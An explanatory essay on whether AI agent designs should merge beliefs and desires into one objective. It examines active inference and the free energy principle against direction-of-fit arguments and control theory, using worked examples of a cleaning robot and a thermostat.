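# Whether beliefs and desires can be merged into one objective in designing AI agents

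## What beliefs and desires do in an agent, and what merging them could mean

Philosophers, economists and people in ordinary conversation usually explain an agent's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are and should change to fit the evidence. Desires (or goals, or preferences) represent what the agent aims to bring about and move it to change the world. Many designs for artificial agents copy this division, with one component that predicts what will happen and another that scores it. Active inference, a theory and design method that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, instead describes perceiving, believing and acting as the minimisation of a single quantity, and represents goals as a kind of expectation. Its critics argue that an outcome's plausibility is different from its desirability, and that a designed agent should keep them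 separate.

A cleaning robot's battery is down to 8 per cent, and its target is a full battery. Its map gives an 80 per cent probability that the charger is in the hall and 20 per cent that it is in the kitchen, because people in the house sometimes move it. Suppose the charger is in the kitchen. When the robot drives into the hall and finds a bare wall, it should lower the 80 per cent. The target doesn't match the facts either, since the battery is nearly flat, but the robot should keep the target and drive on to the kitchen. A robot that did the reverse would keep the map, lower the target to 8 per cent, and stop in the hall with a nearly flat battery and no recorded error.

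### Direction of fit

Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. They usually illustrate it with a passage from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the man's list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" would not fix it. If the detective's list includes butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list.

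According to the encyclopedia's entry, Anscombe was writing about two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it and by doing it, rather than about beliefs and desires. The entry traces the reading in terms of beliefs and desires to John Searle in 1975. That reading prevailed, and in 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith made it more precise. On his account, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the agent has a perception with the content that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive the perception and dispose the agent to bring *p* about.

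In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) collected cases that do not fit Smith's test. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road and still believes that the road is dry. A fan roots for a football team only while it wins, so her desire for victory disappears in the face of contrary facts, just as a belief should. One could fix the puddle case by requiring that the driver *believe* what she sees, but then the test for belief would rely on the notion of belief.

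This seems right as an objection to a definition, but it is a weaker objection to using the idea in engineering. The robot's designer doesn't have to infer from its behaviour which of its numbers are beliefs, because she decides which evidence can overwrite which number. A robot with a decent model of its own camera will also discount a mirage for the same reason the driver does. The difficulty remains for systems whose internal variables nobody wrote by hand. The distinction also doesn't require beliefs and desires to be sentences in the head. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) applies it to "belief-like" and "desire-like" states generally, including patterns of activity in a sensory system and the loss functions of a reward system.

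### How the two combine in a choice

Neither state does much alone. The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about, so that belief already figures in the definition. Expected utility theory turns this partnership into arithmetic. The expected utility of an act *A* is

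EU(*A*) = Σ P*ₐ*(*o*) · U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P*ₐ*(*o*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does *A*, and U(*o*) is a number for how much the agent prefers it. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Changing either the probability or the utilities alone can reverse her choice. If the chance of rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella scores 6, so she leaves it. If the chance of rain stays at 0.6 but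 the utilities become 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the outcomes in the same order as before, but leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so she again leaves it.

So an observer who only sees her leave the house without an umbrella cannot tell whether her beliefs or her desires have changed. The observer could distinguish the two by seeing how she responds to a new forecast, which should change the probability she assigns to rain but not her utilities.

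Probability and utility are also measured on different scales. Unlike a probability of 0.6, a utility of 5 means nothing on its own, because doubling every utility and adding 100 would not change any choice. Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory is an exception, since it allows only rescalings that act on probability and utility together.

### Prior, posterior, surprise and divergence

Active inference makes its case in the language of probability, relying mostly on four terms. Before the robot enters the hall, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the charger being in the hall and 0.2 to its being in the kitchen. These probabilities, held before the evidence comes in, are its *prior*. From the doorway, its camera misses a charger in the hall one time in four and never reports one that is not there. The robot looks and detects nothing. The probability of that observation was 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2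 × 1 = 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence, which is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 for each room.

*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines *surprise* as the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. It measures how badly the observation fitted the robot's model. The observation had a probability of 0.4 under the model, so its surprise is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An observation with a probability of 1 would have had a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 0.01 would have had a surprise of about 4.6 nats.

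The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*s*) · ln [ *Q*(*s*) / *P*(*s*) ]

With the posterior as *Q* and the prior as *P*, this comes to 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats, which is how much one look changed the robot's estimate. The measure is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It is not symmetrical, since swapping the prior and posterior gives 0.19 nats.

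The robot's need for a charger plays no part in these calculations. If the hall were much nearer and the robot raised its 0.5 back towards 0.8 because of this, it would be wishful thinking, which is believing something more firmly because it would be good if it were true.

### Four senses of merging

The boldest proposal is that a single state plays both roles (*same state*). The robot would hold the representation "I am on the charger" so confidently that a mismatch with its sensor readings makes it move its wheels rather than revise the representation. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, who defend active inference, wrote in 2020 that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Yon and colleagues quote this sentence and dispute it, arguing that a single state cannot register where a person's hand now rests and at the same time carry the wish that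 the hand were holding a mug.

A weaker proposal keeps two states but writes both as probabilities (*same units*). If docking has a utility of 3 for the robot and running flat in a corridor has a utility of 0, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each utility and divides by the total. This gives a "preferred" probability of 0.95 for docking and 0.05 for running flat. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) uses this method to turn objective returns into an agent's prior beliefs about outcomes. In nats, docking has a surprise of 0.05 and running flat a surprise of 3.05, and the gap of 3 is the original difference in utility. The robot may still predict that it will dock with a probability of only 0.5, so it can hold two different probabilities for the same outcome, one preferred and one predicted.

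Beliefs and desires can also be merged in the calculation (*same inference*). The robot can assume that it has docked and work out which route it probably took, instead of predicting where each route would lead and scoring the results. With the original map and no initial preference for either route, the probability that it took the hall route is 0.8, so the robot sensibly heads for the hall. But if it also updates the map on the assumption that it went to the hall and docked, its probability that the charger is in the hall rises from 80 per cent to 100. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) also makes beliefs about future states depend on the goal, and its prior beliefs cover the outcomes that people "realistically expect (hope)" to reach. How much harm this kind of merging does depends on whether the optimistic assumption affects only the choice of action or also the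 estimates used for later choices.

Finally, one training process may shape both the part of an agent that predicts and the part that prefers (*same training*). Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn from experience to prefer the outcomes they find they can reach. They present this as an advantage, because designers find reward functions hard to write and often write them badly. They also note that such an agent may settle into a niche that looks like the worst available when judged by ordinary reward. For example, a robot that kept getting stuck behind the sofa could in principle come to prefer being there.

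### Designs that merge in one sense and not in another

In practice, a design can satisfy one of these four without satisfying the others. Rewriting utilities as preferred probabilities doesn't change the robot's behaviour as long as it still picks the act with the best average score, because the logarithm of each preferred probability is the old utility minus a constant. *Same units* is then a change of notation, and it affects behaviour only if the designer also changes the rule for choosing acts. As Sajid and colleagues point out, an agent that tries to *match* a preferred distribution will spend time in each state in proportion to that state's preferred probability, whereas an agent that maximises reward will try to spend all its time in the best one.

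De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, takes the merging further but still keeps beliefs and desires as separate states. His agent plans by inference and minimises a single objective, variational free energy (roughly, a computable upper bound on surprise). The model it plans from is a product of separate factors, including a predictive factor for what the environment will do and a preference factor for which future states the agent wants. An engineer could replace the preference factor without changing the predictive one. The objective also penalises plans that assume a different future from the one the predictive factor implies, which partly guards against the leak just described. Of the four senses of merging, this design meets *same units* and *same inference* but not *same state*.

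The reverse danger is that an agent stores beliefs and preferences separately but still lets its preferences influence its beliefs. Separate storage alone therefore does not prevent wishful thinking. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models motivated belief change in an agent whose beliefs and preferences are distinct components, but whose preferences extend to its own beliefs. The agent settles on the posterior that best balances the appeal of a belief against the KL divergence from what it believed before. Suppose the robot, after looking from the doorway, gives even odds that the charger is in the nearer hall, and attaches one unit of utility to its being there. A simple rule of this kind would raise the probability it assigns to the hall to 73 per cent.

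Even within active inference, whether a model includes desires depends on what it is a model of. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, distinguish models of motor control, which need not include desires, from models of decision-making, which have terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for assessing agency in AI systems, also treats an agent's posterior over hidden states as its beliefs and its preferences over observations as its desires. It counts having both as a merit of the approach.

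### The case for one objective and the case for two

The engineering argument for a single objective rests on simplicity. Robot builders now take perception, learning, planning and control from different disciplines and join them by hand, and de Vries doubts that continuing this way will close the gap between robots and animals. If all of these are one kind of inference, the same machinery can run them and scale back its computation smoothly when time or power is short. Exploration needs no separate bonus, because the score for a plan, its expected free energy, already favours informative observations as well as preferred outcomes. De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons, so the case rests on design rather than measured performance. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) makes a bolder claim about psychology, that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire itself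 as a layered inference that begins with the agent's emotional state.

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, objects that wanting something and expecting it are different, since either can occur without the other. He also argues that if we say a thermostat "predicts" a constant room temperature and makes the prediction come true, the word no longer captures what is special about a weather-forecasting supercomputer. His more technical argument is that predicting and acting require at least partly different learning algorithms, even if one equation covers both, because an agent whose prediction fails can observe what it should have predicted, while an agent whose action turns out badly doesn't observe which action would have been best.

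An agent can want something without expecting it, which is a strong objection to *same state*. It is a weak objection to a robot that predicts docking at 0.5 and prefers it at 0.95, because that robot clearly wants what it does not expect. The argument about learning signals still applies when the notation changes, because it is about what corrects each part of the agent when something goes wrong.

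## One quantity minimised by both perceiving and acting

The cleaning robot could calculate its surprise at the bare wall because it had to sum over only two rooms. An animal would have to sum over every state its surroundings might be in, and Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *The free energy principle for action and perception* that the number of calculations can grow exponentially. Active inference therefore replaces surprise with variational free energy, which the agent can compute.

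### A bound on surprise

Let *x* be the hidden state (here, the room that holds the charger), *o* the observation, and *Q*(*x*) the agent's current estimate. *P* is the agent's generative model, a probability model of how hidden states produce observations. The free energy of the estimate is

F = Σ *Q*(*x*) · ln [ *Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*, *o*) ]

The agent can compute *P*(*x*, *o*), because it is the prior probability of the state times the probability of the observation in that state. But *P*(*x*, *o*) also equals the posterior *P*(*x* | *o*) times *P*(*o*), and substituting this gives

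F = KL( *Q*(*x*) ‖ *P*(*x* | *o*) ) − ln *P*(*o*)

The last term is the surprise. Since a KL divergence is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise, and the two are equal only when *Q* matches the posterior. An agent that adjusts *Q* to lower F therefore moves towards the answer that Bayes' rule would give, without calculating *P*(*o*).

If the robot sees the bare wall and keeps its map at 80 per cent for the hall, its free energy is 1.11 nats. If it revises the map to even odds, free energy falls to 0.92 nats, which equals the surprise calculated earlier. No further revision can lower it, so to get below 0.92 nats the robot would have to see something else.

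An agent can lower its free energy by changing its estimate to fit the observation, or by acting to change the observation. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a fish, which is normally in water. Being out of water is surprising under a model of a fish's normal life. A more accurate estimate of its position on the riverbank won't help much, so the fish has to get back into the water. Friston's free energy principle generalises this to the claim that any system that keeps itself in existence can be described as minimising free energy.

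### From predicting sensations to moving the body

Researchers worked out the perceptual half first. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain infers the causes of its sensations. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues later built learning algorithms around a function resembling free energy, and Hinton named them Helmholtz machines. Predictive coding applied a similar idea to the cortex. A higher area sends down a prediction of the activity in the area below it, the lower area sends back the difference between the prediction and its actual activity, and the higher area revises its prediction until the difference is small. Each prediction in this scheme is a belief in the ordinary sense, because a mismatch changes it.

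Friston then let the body respond to the same error. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) describes how this might work. The motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals that receptors in a muscle will produce if the movement happens. The spinal cord compares this with their current signals, and the difference activates the motor neurons, so the muscle contracts until the signals match the prediction. The same circuit produces the knee-jerk reflex. It reduces the error by changing the signals through movement, whereas elsewhere the brain reduces error by correcting the prediction.

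The conventional account of movement requires both an inverse model, which converts a desired sensation into muscle commands, and a forward model, which uses a copy of those commands to predict the result. Active inference needs only one predictive model and leaves the rest to the reflexes. Adams and colleagues support this with anatomical evidence that the fibres descending from the motor cortex share many features with those that, on the predictive coding account, carry predictions down through the visual cortex. This evidence fits their theory, but it would also fit a signal that sets a target for the reflex. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes the descending prediction as a "target or *set point*", which is also the engineering term for the temperature selected on a thermostat.

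### A thermostat that minimises free energy

The equations become simple when every distribution is Gaussian. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is half the squared distance from its mean, multiplied by its precision (the inverse of its variance), plus a constant. Suppose a thermostat has a sensor reading *s*, an estimate μ of the room's temperature, and a prior η for that temperature. If the estimate is a single best value, and we leave out the constants, its free energy is

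F = ½ [ π*ₛ*(*s* − μ)² + π*ₚ*(μ − η)² ]

where π*ₛ* is the precision of the sensor and π*ₚ* the precision of the prior. The prior is 22°, which is formally what the thermostat expects the temperature to be before it takes a reading. It is also the temperature that the householder wants. The room is at 18° and the reading is accurate.

The thermostat perceives by finding the estimate μ that minimises F. This μ is the average of the reading and the prior, weighted by their precisions. If both precisions are 1, the estimate is 20° and F is 4. F would be 8 if the estimate were 18° or 22°.

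The thermostat acts by heating the room, which raises *s*. F falls as *s* moves towards μ, and the strength of this pull is π*ₛ*(μ − *s*), which is 2 at the start. The estimate rises as the room warms. When the room reaches 20°, the estimate is 21° and F is 1. At 22°, the reading, estimate and prior all agree, so F and the pull are both 0.

Raising the precision of the prior makes the goal stronger. With πₚ = 9, the estimate is 21.6° and the pull is 3.6. In both cases the pull equals the error in the estimate, so in this example the agent acts only to the extent that it misjudges the temperature. With πₚ = 0, it estimates the temperature correctly and does not act.

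| Sensor precision | Prior precision | Estimate | Error in the estimate | Pull to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18° | 0° | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20° | 2° | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 21.6° | 3.6° | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 18.04° | 0.04° | 3.96 |

*Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in a simulated controller. One parameter sets how strongly the target attracts the estimate, and it works much like the prior's precision. With this parameter at 0.1, the estimate stayed near the true position. At 8, the estimate was close to the target and far from the true position. Larger values also made the controller overshoot and oscillate.

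The last row of the table qualifies this. The pull is the error multiplied by the sensor's precision, so a designer who sets the precision to 100 gets a pull of nearly 4 from an error of 0.04°. She can make the error very small, but in this design she can't remove it without also removing the pull.

Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, show that a robot using this type of controller has an accurate belief about its current position only once it has reached its target. The error in this belief also makes other estimates that depend on it inaccurate. For example, a robot that learns how noisy its sensor is does so from the gap between readings and estimates. Our thermostat, with both precisions at 1, would have a gap of 2° and infer a noise variance of 4 for a sensor that has no noise. It would then lower the sensor's precision to 0.25,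 which would move its estimate to 21.2° and widen the gap. For similar reasons, a robot that uses prediction errors to detect broken sensors can raise false alarms about working ones.

Baioumy and colleagues attribute these faults to this controller rather than to active inference in general. Their replacement moves the target from the prior for the current state to a separate term that gives the probability of each action in a given state. The robot then estimates its position without reference to where it should be. The design still minimises free energy for both perception and action, but it no longer merges belief and desire in the sense of *same state*.

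### Estimating first and then controlling

Control engineers would usually instead have the thermostat estimate that the room is at 18°, compare this with the target of 22°, and heat according to the 4° gap. The heater can come on without any error in the estimate. This design is based on the separation principle, which gives conditions under which an engineer can design the best estimator and the best controller independently, connect them, and still have the best overall system. The standard combination, called LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian) control, uses a Kalman–Bucy filter to estimate hidden states from noisy readings. It feeds the estimate into a controller that minimises a cost function, which is the only place the target appears.

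Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory*, list five conditions for the principle. The system must be linear, its noise must be Gaussian, the size of the noise must be known, and the cost must be quadratic. The estimator must also know every input that affects the system, including the controller's commands, so that it can discount their effects. They argue that an animal might roughly satisfy the first four, but that it either has a copy of its motor commands or doesn't, and active inference works without one. They acknowledge that a robot can easily be given this copy. The fifth condition is still demanding, because the estimator must also know any outside forces on the system.

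In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019), the same two researchers tested what happens when an outside force is unknown. They simulated a one-kilogram block on a frictionless surface, which control theorists call a double integrator. The agent had noisy readings and had to bring the block from a random position and velocity to rest at position zero. They ran five examples of each design.

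With no outside force on the block, all five LQG agents stopped it at the target, and their estimates followed its true path. Baltieri and Buckley then added a force that the agents' model didn't include. The agents slowed the block but let it drift away from the target, and their estimates became inaccurate.

The active inference agents used a deliberately false model, in which an imaginary spring pulled the block towards zero and an imaginary damper slowed it. The agents acted to reduce the difference between their readings and the model's predictions. All five reached the target, although their estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate throughout. They also held the block in place when the unknown force began.

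The result shows that an agent can control something well without accurate estimates. It is weaker evidence that inaccurate estimates help. Baltieri and Buckley explain that the active inference agents resisted the force because their scheme is equivalent to a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its rate of change and its accumulated total. Responding to the accumulated total makes the agent keep pushing harder for as long as any error remains. Engineers can add the same response to a controller that keeps estimation and control separate. The comparison was also uneven, because the active inference agents sensed acceleration as well as position and velocity, and nobody had tuned the LQG agents' parameters.

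Accumulating errors has its own drawback. Baioumy and colleagues point out that if a robot arm hits an obstacle and can't reach its target, the control signal keeps growing until the motors reach their limit. Engineers call this integrator windup.

Baltieri and Buckley conclude more generally from the mathematics of their agent that if its estimates were fully accurate, action would have no prediction errors to remove, and the agent would become "a simple mirror of its world". This is true of any agent whose actions respond only to such errors, but not of the LQG agent, which acts on the gap between an accurate estimate and a target.

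### Discounting the senses in order to move

If a hand is lying still, its receptors signal that it is still. Predictive coding should then correct the prediction that the hand is moving before the reflexes have time to fulfil it. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, reply that the brain lowers the precision of sensory evidence during movement. Psychologists had already observed that people feel self-produced sensations less strongly than external ones, which is one reason it is so hard to tickle oneself. Brown and colleagues propose that movement depends on this effect, which is called sensory attenuation.

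In one simulation, an agent could press on something. One of its senses registered only the force it produced, while the other registered that force plus any external force. The agent had a firm prior that it was about to press, and a parameter γ controlled how far sensory precision fell as the force rose. With γ at 6, the agent pressed as predicted. With γ at 2, the sensory evidence overwhelmed the prior, and the agent confidently inferred that nothing was happening and hardly moved. The change seems gradual, because in a wider sweep of values in the same paper, movement at γ = 2 was about half its maximum.

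The model also reproduces an illusion found in experiments. When people try to match a force by pressing on themselves, they press too hard. Brown and colleagues assumed that people report the highest value they are 90 per cent confident the force exceeds. Lower sensory precision makes the agent less certain of its own force, which lowers this value, so it presses harder to compensate. The simulated results closely resemble the human ones, but they depend on this assumption about reporting.

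A rival explanation is that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the touch and partly cancel it. *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task* still describes the effect this way. Brown and colleagues object that people also feel an experimenter's touches less strongly while moving, and up to 400 milliseconds before they start to move. A copy of the person's own command couldn't predict those touches. This finding is better evidence for their account than the illusion, which both accounts can explain.

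An agent that attenuates its senses in this way may miss external events. Brown and colleagues also simulated an agent with little attenuation and firmer priors to compensate. It moved, and it perceived the forces accurately, but it wrongly inferred that something was pushing back against its finger. They compare this with schizophrenia, in which people are less prone to the illusion but may have delusions that someone else is controlling their actions.

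This reply accepts that the agent has to override its senses, and explains how a brain could do so briefly and usefully. The thermostat shows that minimising free energy doesn't always require attenuating the senses. Its pull to act was slightly stronger when the sensor's precision was 100 than when the prior's was 9, because a high sensor precision shrinks the error but the error is then multiplied by that precision. The need for attenuation therefore comes from the model of movement that Brown and colleagues use. Attenuation is also not obviously worth copying in a robot, which would give least weight to its touch sensors while moving, when it was most likely to hit something.

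### The dark room

One objection to the claim that agents minimise surprise is that they would then find a dark, silent room and stay there, which they don't. Suppose the cleaning robot's model contains only its map and its camera, and the charger is in the kitchen. The robot's surprise at seeing the bare wall in the hall falls with each look, from 0.47 nats to 0.16 and then 0.05. If it went to the kitchen and found the charger, its camera would still miss the charger one time in four, so its surprise would average 0.56 nats a look. It would therefore minimise surprise by staring at the wall until its battery ran out.

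The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the dark-room objection in a recent book, concluding that "there's more to life than that". Friston, Thornton and Clark had replied in 2012 that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states the reply formally. It distinguishes the long-run average surprise of an agent's states, H[*S*], from their average surprise under a particular model *m*, H[*S* | *m*]. Agents minimise the second. Most agents' models give a very low probability to being shut in a dark room, so they would find the room highly surprising however monotonous it was. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that this might not be true of a bat.

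The thermostat example fits this reply. With both precisions at 1, the thermostat's free energy in a cellar at a constant 5° is 72.25, even after it has found its best estimate. In a room that keeps switching between 21° and 23°, its free energy is only 0.25, although the cellar is far easier to predict.

This depends on the prior staying at 22°. If η were an ordinary expectation that the thermostat updated over a winter in the cellar, η would fall towards 5°, free energy would fall towards 0, and the heater would stay off. The reply therefore needs priors that contrary experience can't easily change. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives examples, such as an innate, evolved aversion to dehydration, though it allows that learning can shape other priors.

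Desires seem to return here as fixed priors, at least in function. The thermostat's 22° plays the same role as the robot's target of a full battery, because it persists despite contrary evidence and leads the agent to change the world. Whether that makes it a desire in the full sense is a separate question. Buckley and colleagues say that such expectations "effectively encode the organism's desires", and note the implicit assumption that satisfying them helps the organism survive. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also finds that an agent's preferences shift the minimum of free energy from the point where its model best fits its environment to one that also depends on which outcomes it values.

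In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) ask whether reward is necessary to explain adaptive behaviour, and conclude that the best policies correspond to priors on how hidden states will unfold. Reward is then no longer a basic term. But something still has to make the priors favour water over the riverbank, and minimising surprise can't do that.

The reply therefore answers the objection but makes the theory less informative. Until someone specifies an agent's priors, we can't use the theory to predict whether the agent will leave the room. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to explain animal behaviour. It matters less to a designer, who can choose the priors herself. She has to decide which temperature to write into the priors and make sure that learning doesn't change it, just as she would if she called it a goal.

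### Whether the thermostat predicts anything

Byrnes objects to calling a thermostat's set point a prediction because he distinguishes explicit from implicit prediction. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he describes explicit prediction as creating a signal now that is "optimized to approximate a different signal that will occur in the future". A weather model does this. A thermostat predicts only implicitly, in that it acts as though it had made a prediction. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* criticises him for leaving both terms undefined, which seems unfair for explicit prediction, given that description.

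By this test, the thermostat's 22° is not an explicit prediction. If the heater breaks and the room stays at 18° for a month, nothing adjusts the 22° to match later readings. A weather model that forecast 22° throughout that month would need correcting. The estimate μ is a mixed case because the thermostat fits it partly to the reading and partly to the set point. The muscle predictions that Adams and colleagues describe do tend to match later sensations, because the reflexes make them come true. *Flexible intentions* accordingly calls active inference a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

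Byrnes also offers a practical test, a quiz about thermostats in which two of them control one heater. Anyone who thinks of them as feedback controllers can see that the room will settle near the lower set point if the heater comes on only when both call for heat, and near the higher one if either is enough. Adding the two thermostats' free energies and minimising the total would instead suggest a temperature in between. A careful modeller could get the right answers by including the wiring in the model, but she would probably have worked them out from the wiring already.

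*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that control theory suits systems that engineers have designed, but is a very incomplete guide to brains and trained neural networks, whose structure nobody planned. It argues that a general vocabulary is useful for these systems, and that in them "goals are just beliefs about the future". This is a fair defence of using the vocabulary to analyse existing systems, but it has less force for someone designing a controller, who knows which number is the target.

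The reply also concedes a gap between the free energy principle and active inference. On its reading, the principle's mathematics covers an agent's beliefs about the present but doesn't explain where the agent's beliefs about the future, including its goals, come from. Active inference adds these as assumptions. Byrnes goes further and calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, which he says its proponents accept. He compares it to a theorem, which may or may not be useful. On either view, the principle alone gives a designer no reason to store a target temperature as an expectation about the room.

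## Whether one state can be both a belief and a desire

The thermostat's 22° works like a desire, although active inference treats it as an expectation. If one state really could be both, an agent would need only one kind of state. Direction of fit gives us an argument that this is impossible:

1. A belief that *p* should give way when the agent gets good evidence that *p* is false.
2. A desire that *p* should survive the same evidence and move the agent to make *p* true.
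3. A single state can't both give way to a piece of evidence and survive it.
4. So no single state can respond correctly to that evidence as both a belief and a desire.

The argument is only about whether a state can be both a belief and a desire at the same time. A state could still be a belief at one time and a desire at another, and beliefs and desires could still consist of the same material, such as probability distributions. If the argument works, it rules out *same state* but not the other three kinds of merging.

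If a state moves only partway towards the evidence, it becomes both a bad belief and a bad desire. Suppose the cleaning robot has a single number for its battery level, which starts at 100 per cent, and the sensor reads 8. If the robot averages the two, the number falls to 54. The robot now overestimates its charge by 46 points, so it may set off for a room it can't reach. It will also stop charging once the reading matches the number, at 54 per cent or lower, instead of charging fully.

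The thermostat doesn't stop early in this way, because its estimate changes while its prior stays at 22°. However, the estimate is still wrong until the room is warm.

Yon and colleagues argue that precision creates this conflict in the brain. They treat precision as zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. If a prediction has enough weight to work as a desire, it then has too much to work as a belief. Their argument holds for the thermostat's estimate, in which the weights on the reading and the prior always add up to 1. It holds less clearly for action, since the thermostat with a very precise sensor gave its prior almost no weight and still acted strongly. An agent can therefore act strongly and keep an accurate estimate, but only if it stores its target separately from that estimate.

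People also seem to perceive an action while carrying it out. If something unexpectedly disturbs a person's hand while she is reaching for an object, she can see the disturbance and correct for it before the movement ends. Yon and colleagues cite this against the idea that the brain suspends perception of an action until it is complete. They allow that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but claim that others must.

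### Wanting without expecting

In a December 2024 addition to *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes objects that wanting and expecting can occur without each other. He thinks this is deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference, and says he has yet to see anyone address it in a way that makes sense to him.

A person's belief about how likely an outcome is can change without changing how much they want it, and vice versa. A patient whose only treatment cures one person in twenty puts her chance of a cure at 0.05 and wants to be cured more than anything else. If a new trial shows that the treatment cures twelve people in twenty, her expectation should rise to 0.6, but she need not want the cure any more than before. A student is 90 per cent sure that he has failed an exam and dreads the result. If he gets a job that doesn't depend on the exam, he may stop caring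 about the result, but he should still be 90 per cent sure that he failed.

A single number can't represent two quantities that vary independently. A defender of *same state* could reply that a prediction in active inference has two numbers, an expected value and a precision, and that the precision could represent the desire. But precision already represents how reliable the agent takes the prediction to be. If the patient gave the prediction that she will recover a high precision because she wanted it to be true, she would discount the doctor's figures and become confident of a cure, whereas the patient in the example only hopes for one.

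The psychologists Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), had already raised the problem for predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain predicts its inputs and reduces the errors. Someone going out for the evening predicts that he will drink too much, so he asks friends to keep an eye on him and takes less cash. If people act to make their predictions come true, his prediction should lead him to drink more, and his friends, who now expect it too, should encourage him. Similarly, someone who expects a stock-market crash doesn't try to cause one.

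Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The first is that the drinker doesn't know what he really predicts, but this would make him implausibly ignorant of himself. The second is that he predicts he will either drink too much or take steps to avoid it. But it's hard to say what limits such either-or predictions, and they don't explain the person who expects a crash and does nothing.

A more promising reply is that only precise predictions about the body's own signals cause movement. This works for the crash, since no muscle signal corresponds to it. It works less well for the drinker, because he is predicting his own actions, though not yet in the detail needed to move a muscle. It also doesn't explain the patient's desire, since being cured isn't a movement either.

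### Whether predictions can motivate

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Colin Klein (2018) argues that the dark room is a serious problem because it shows how little a prediction can do to motivate anyone. A person lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that she will get hungrier and then die, but this prediction gives her no reason to get up.

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), develop the point with thirst. Suppose a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking. She can remove the mismatch by finding water, or by predicting that she won't drink after all. The second is often easier, so something must stop her from doing it. One could make the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" impossible to revise, but people go without drinking when they learn that the water is unsafe, when they're fasting for religious reasons, or when they're on hunger strike. One could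 add exceptions for these cases, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, so it's unclear how the exceptions could get into a prediction that can't change. With enough exceptions, the prediction would also describe what people do without explaining it.

Klein later raised a more general version of this difficulty, which *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes. Predictions that cause action must resist revision, but an agent that learns what is worth having must be able to revise them. Ordinary Bayesian updating would revise them in the wrong circumstances. An agent lost in a desert, for example, would take each hour without water as evidence that it doesn't drink when thirsty, and would become less and less inclined to look for water. Learning what is worth having is easier for an agent with separate desires. When it learns that the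 tap water is contaminated, it can start to prefer bottled drinks without changing its other beliefs.

The premise that desires should survive contrary evidence is therefore more accurate if it lets desires respond to evidence about what is worth having. A desire for water should survive evidence that one isn't drinking yet, but it needn't survive evidence that the water is poisonous. A belief that one is drinking should give way to the first kind of evidence and survive the second, since poison doesn't affect whether one is drinking. Sobel and Copp's fan, who wants her team to win only while it is winning, is an odd case but still an exception.

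Klein raises another problem. On most versions of predictive processing, a person perceives the brain's best current hypothesis about the world. If that hypothesis were also the goal, people would act by hallucinating that they had already achieved the goal. Klein calls this absurd and suggests that predictions about actions would work better than predictions about states, because the organism could then accurately perceive both the problem and its own progress.

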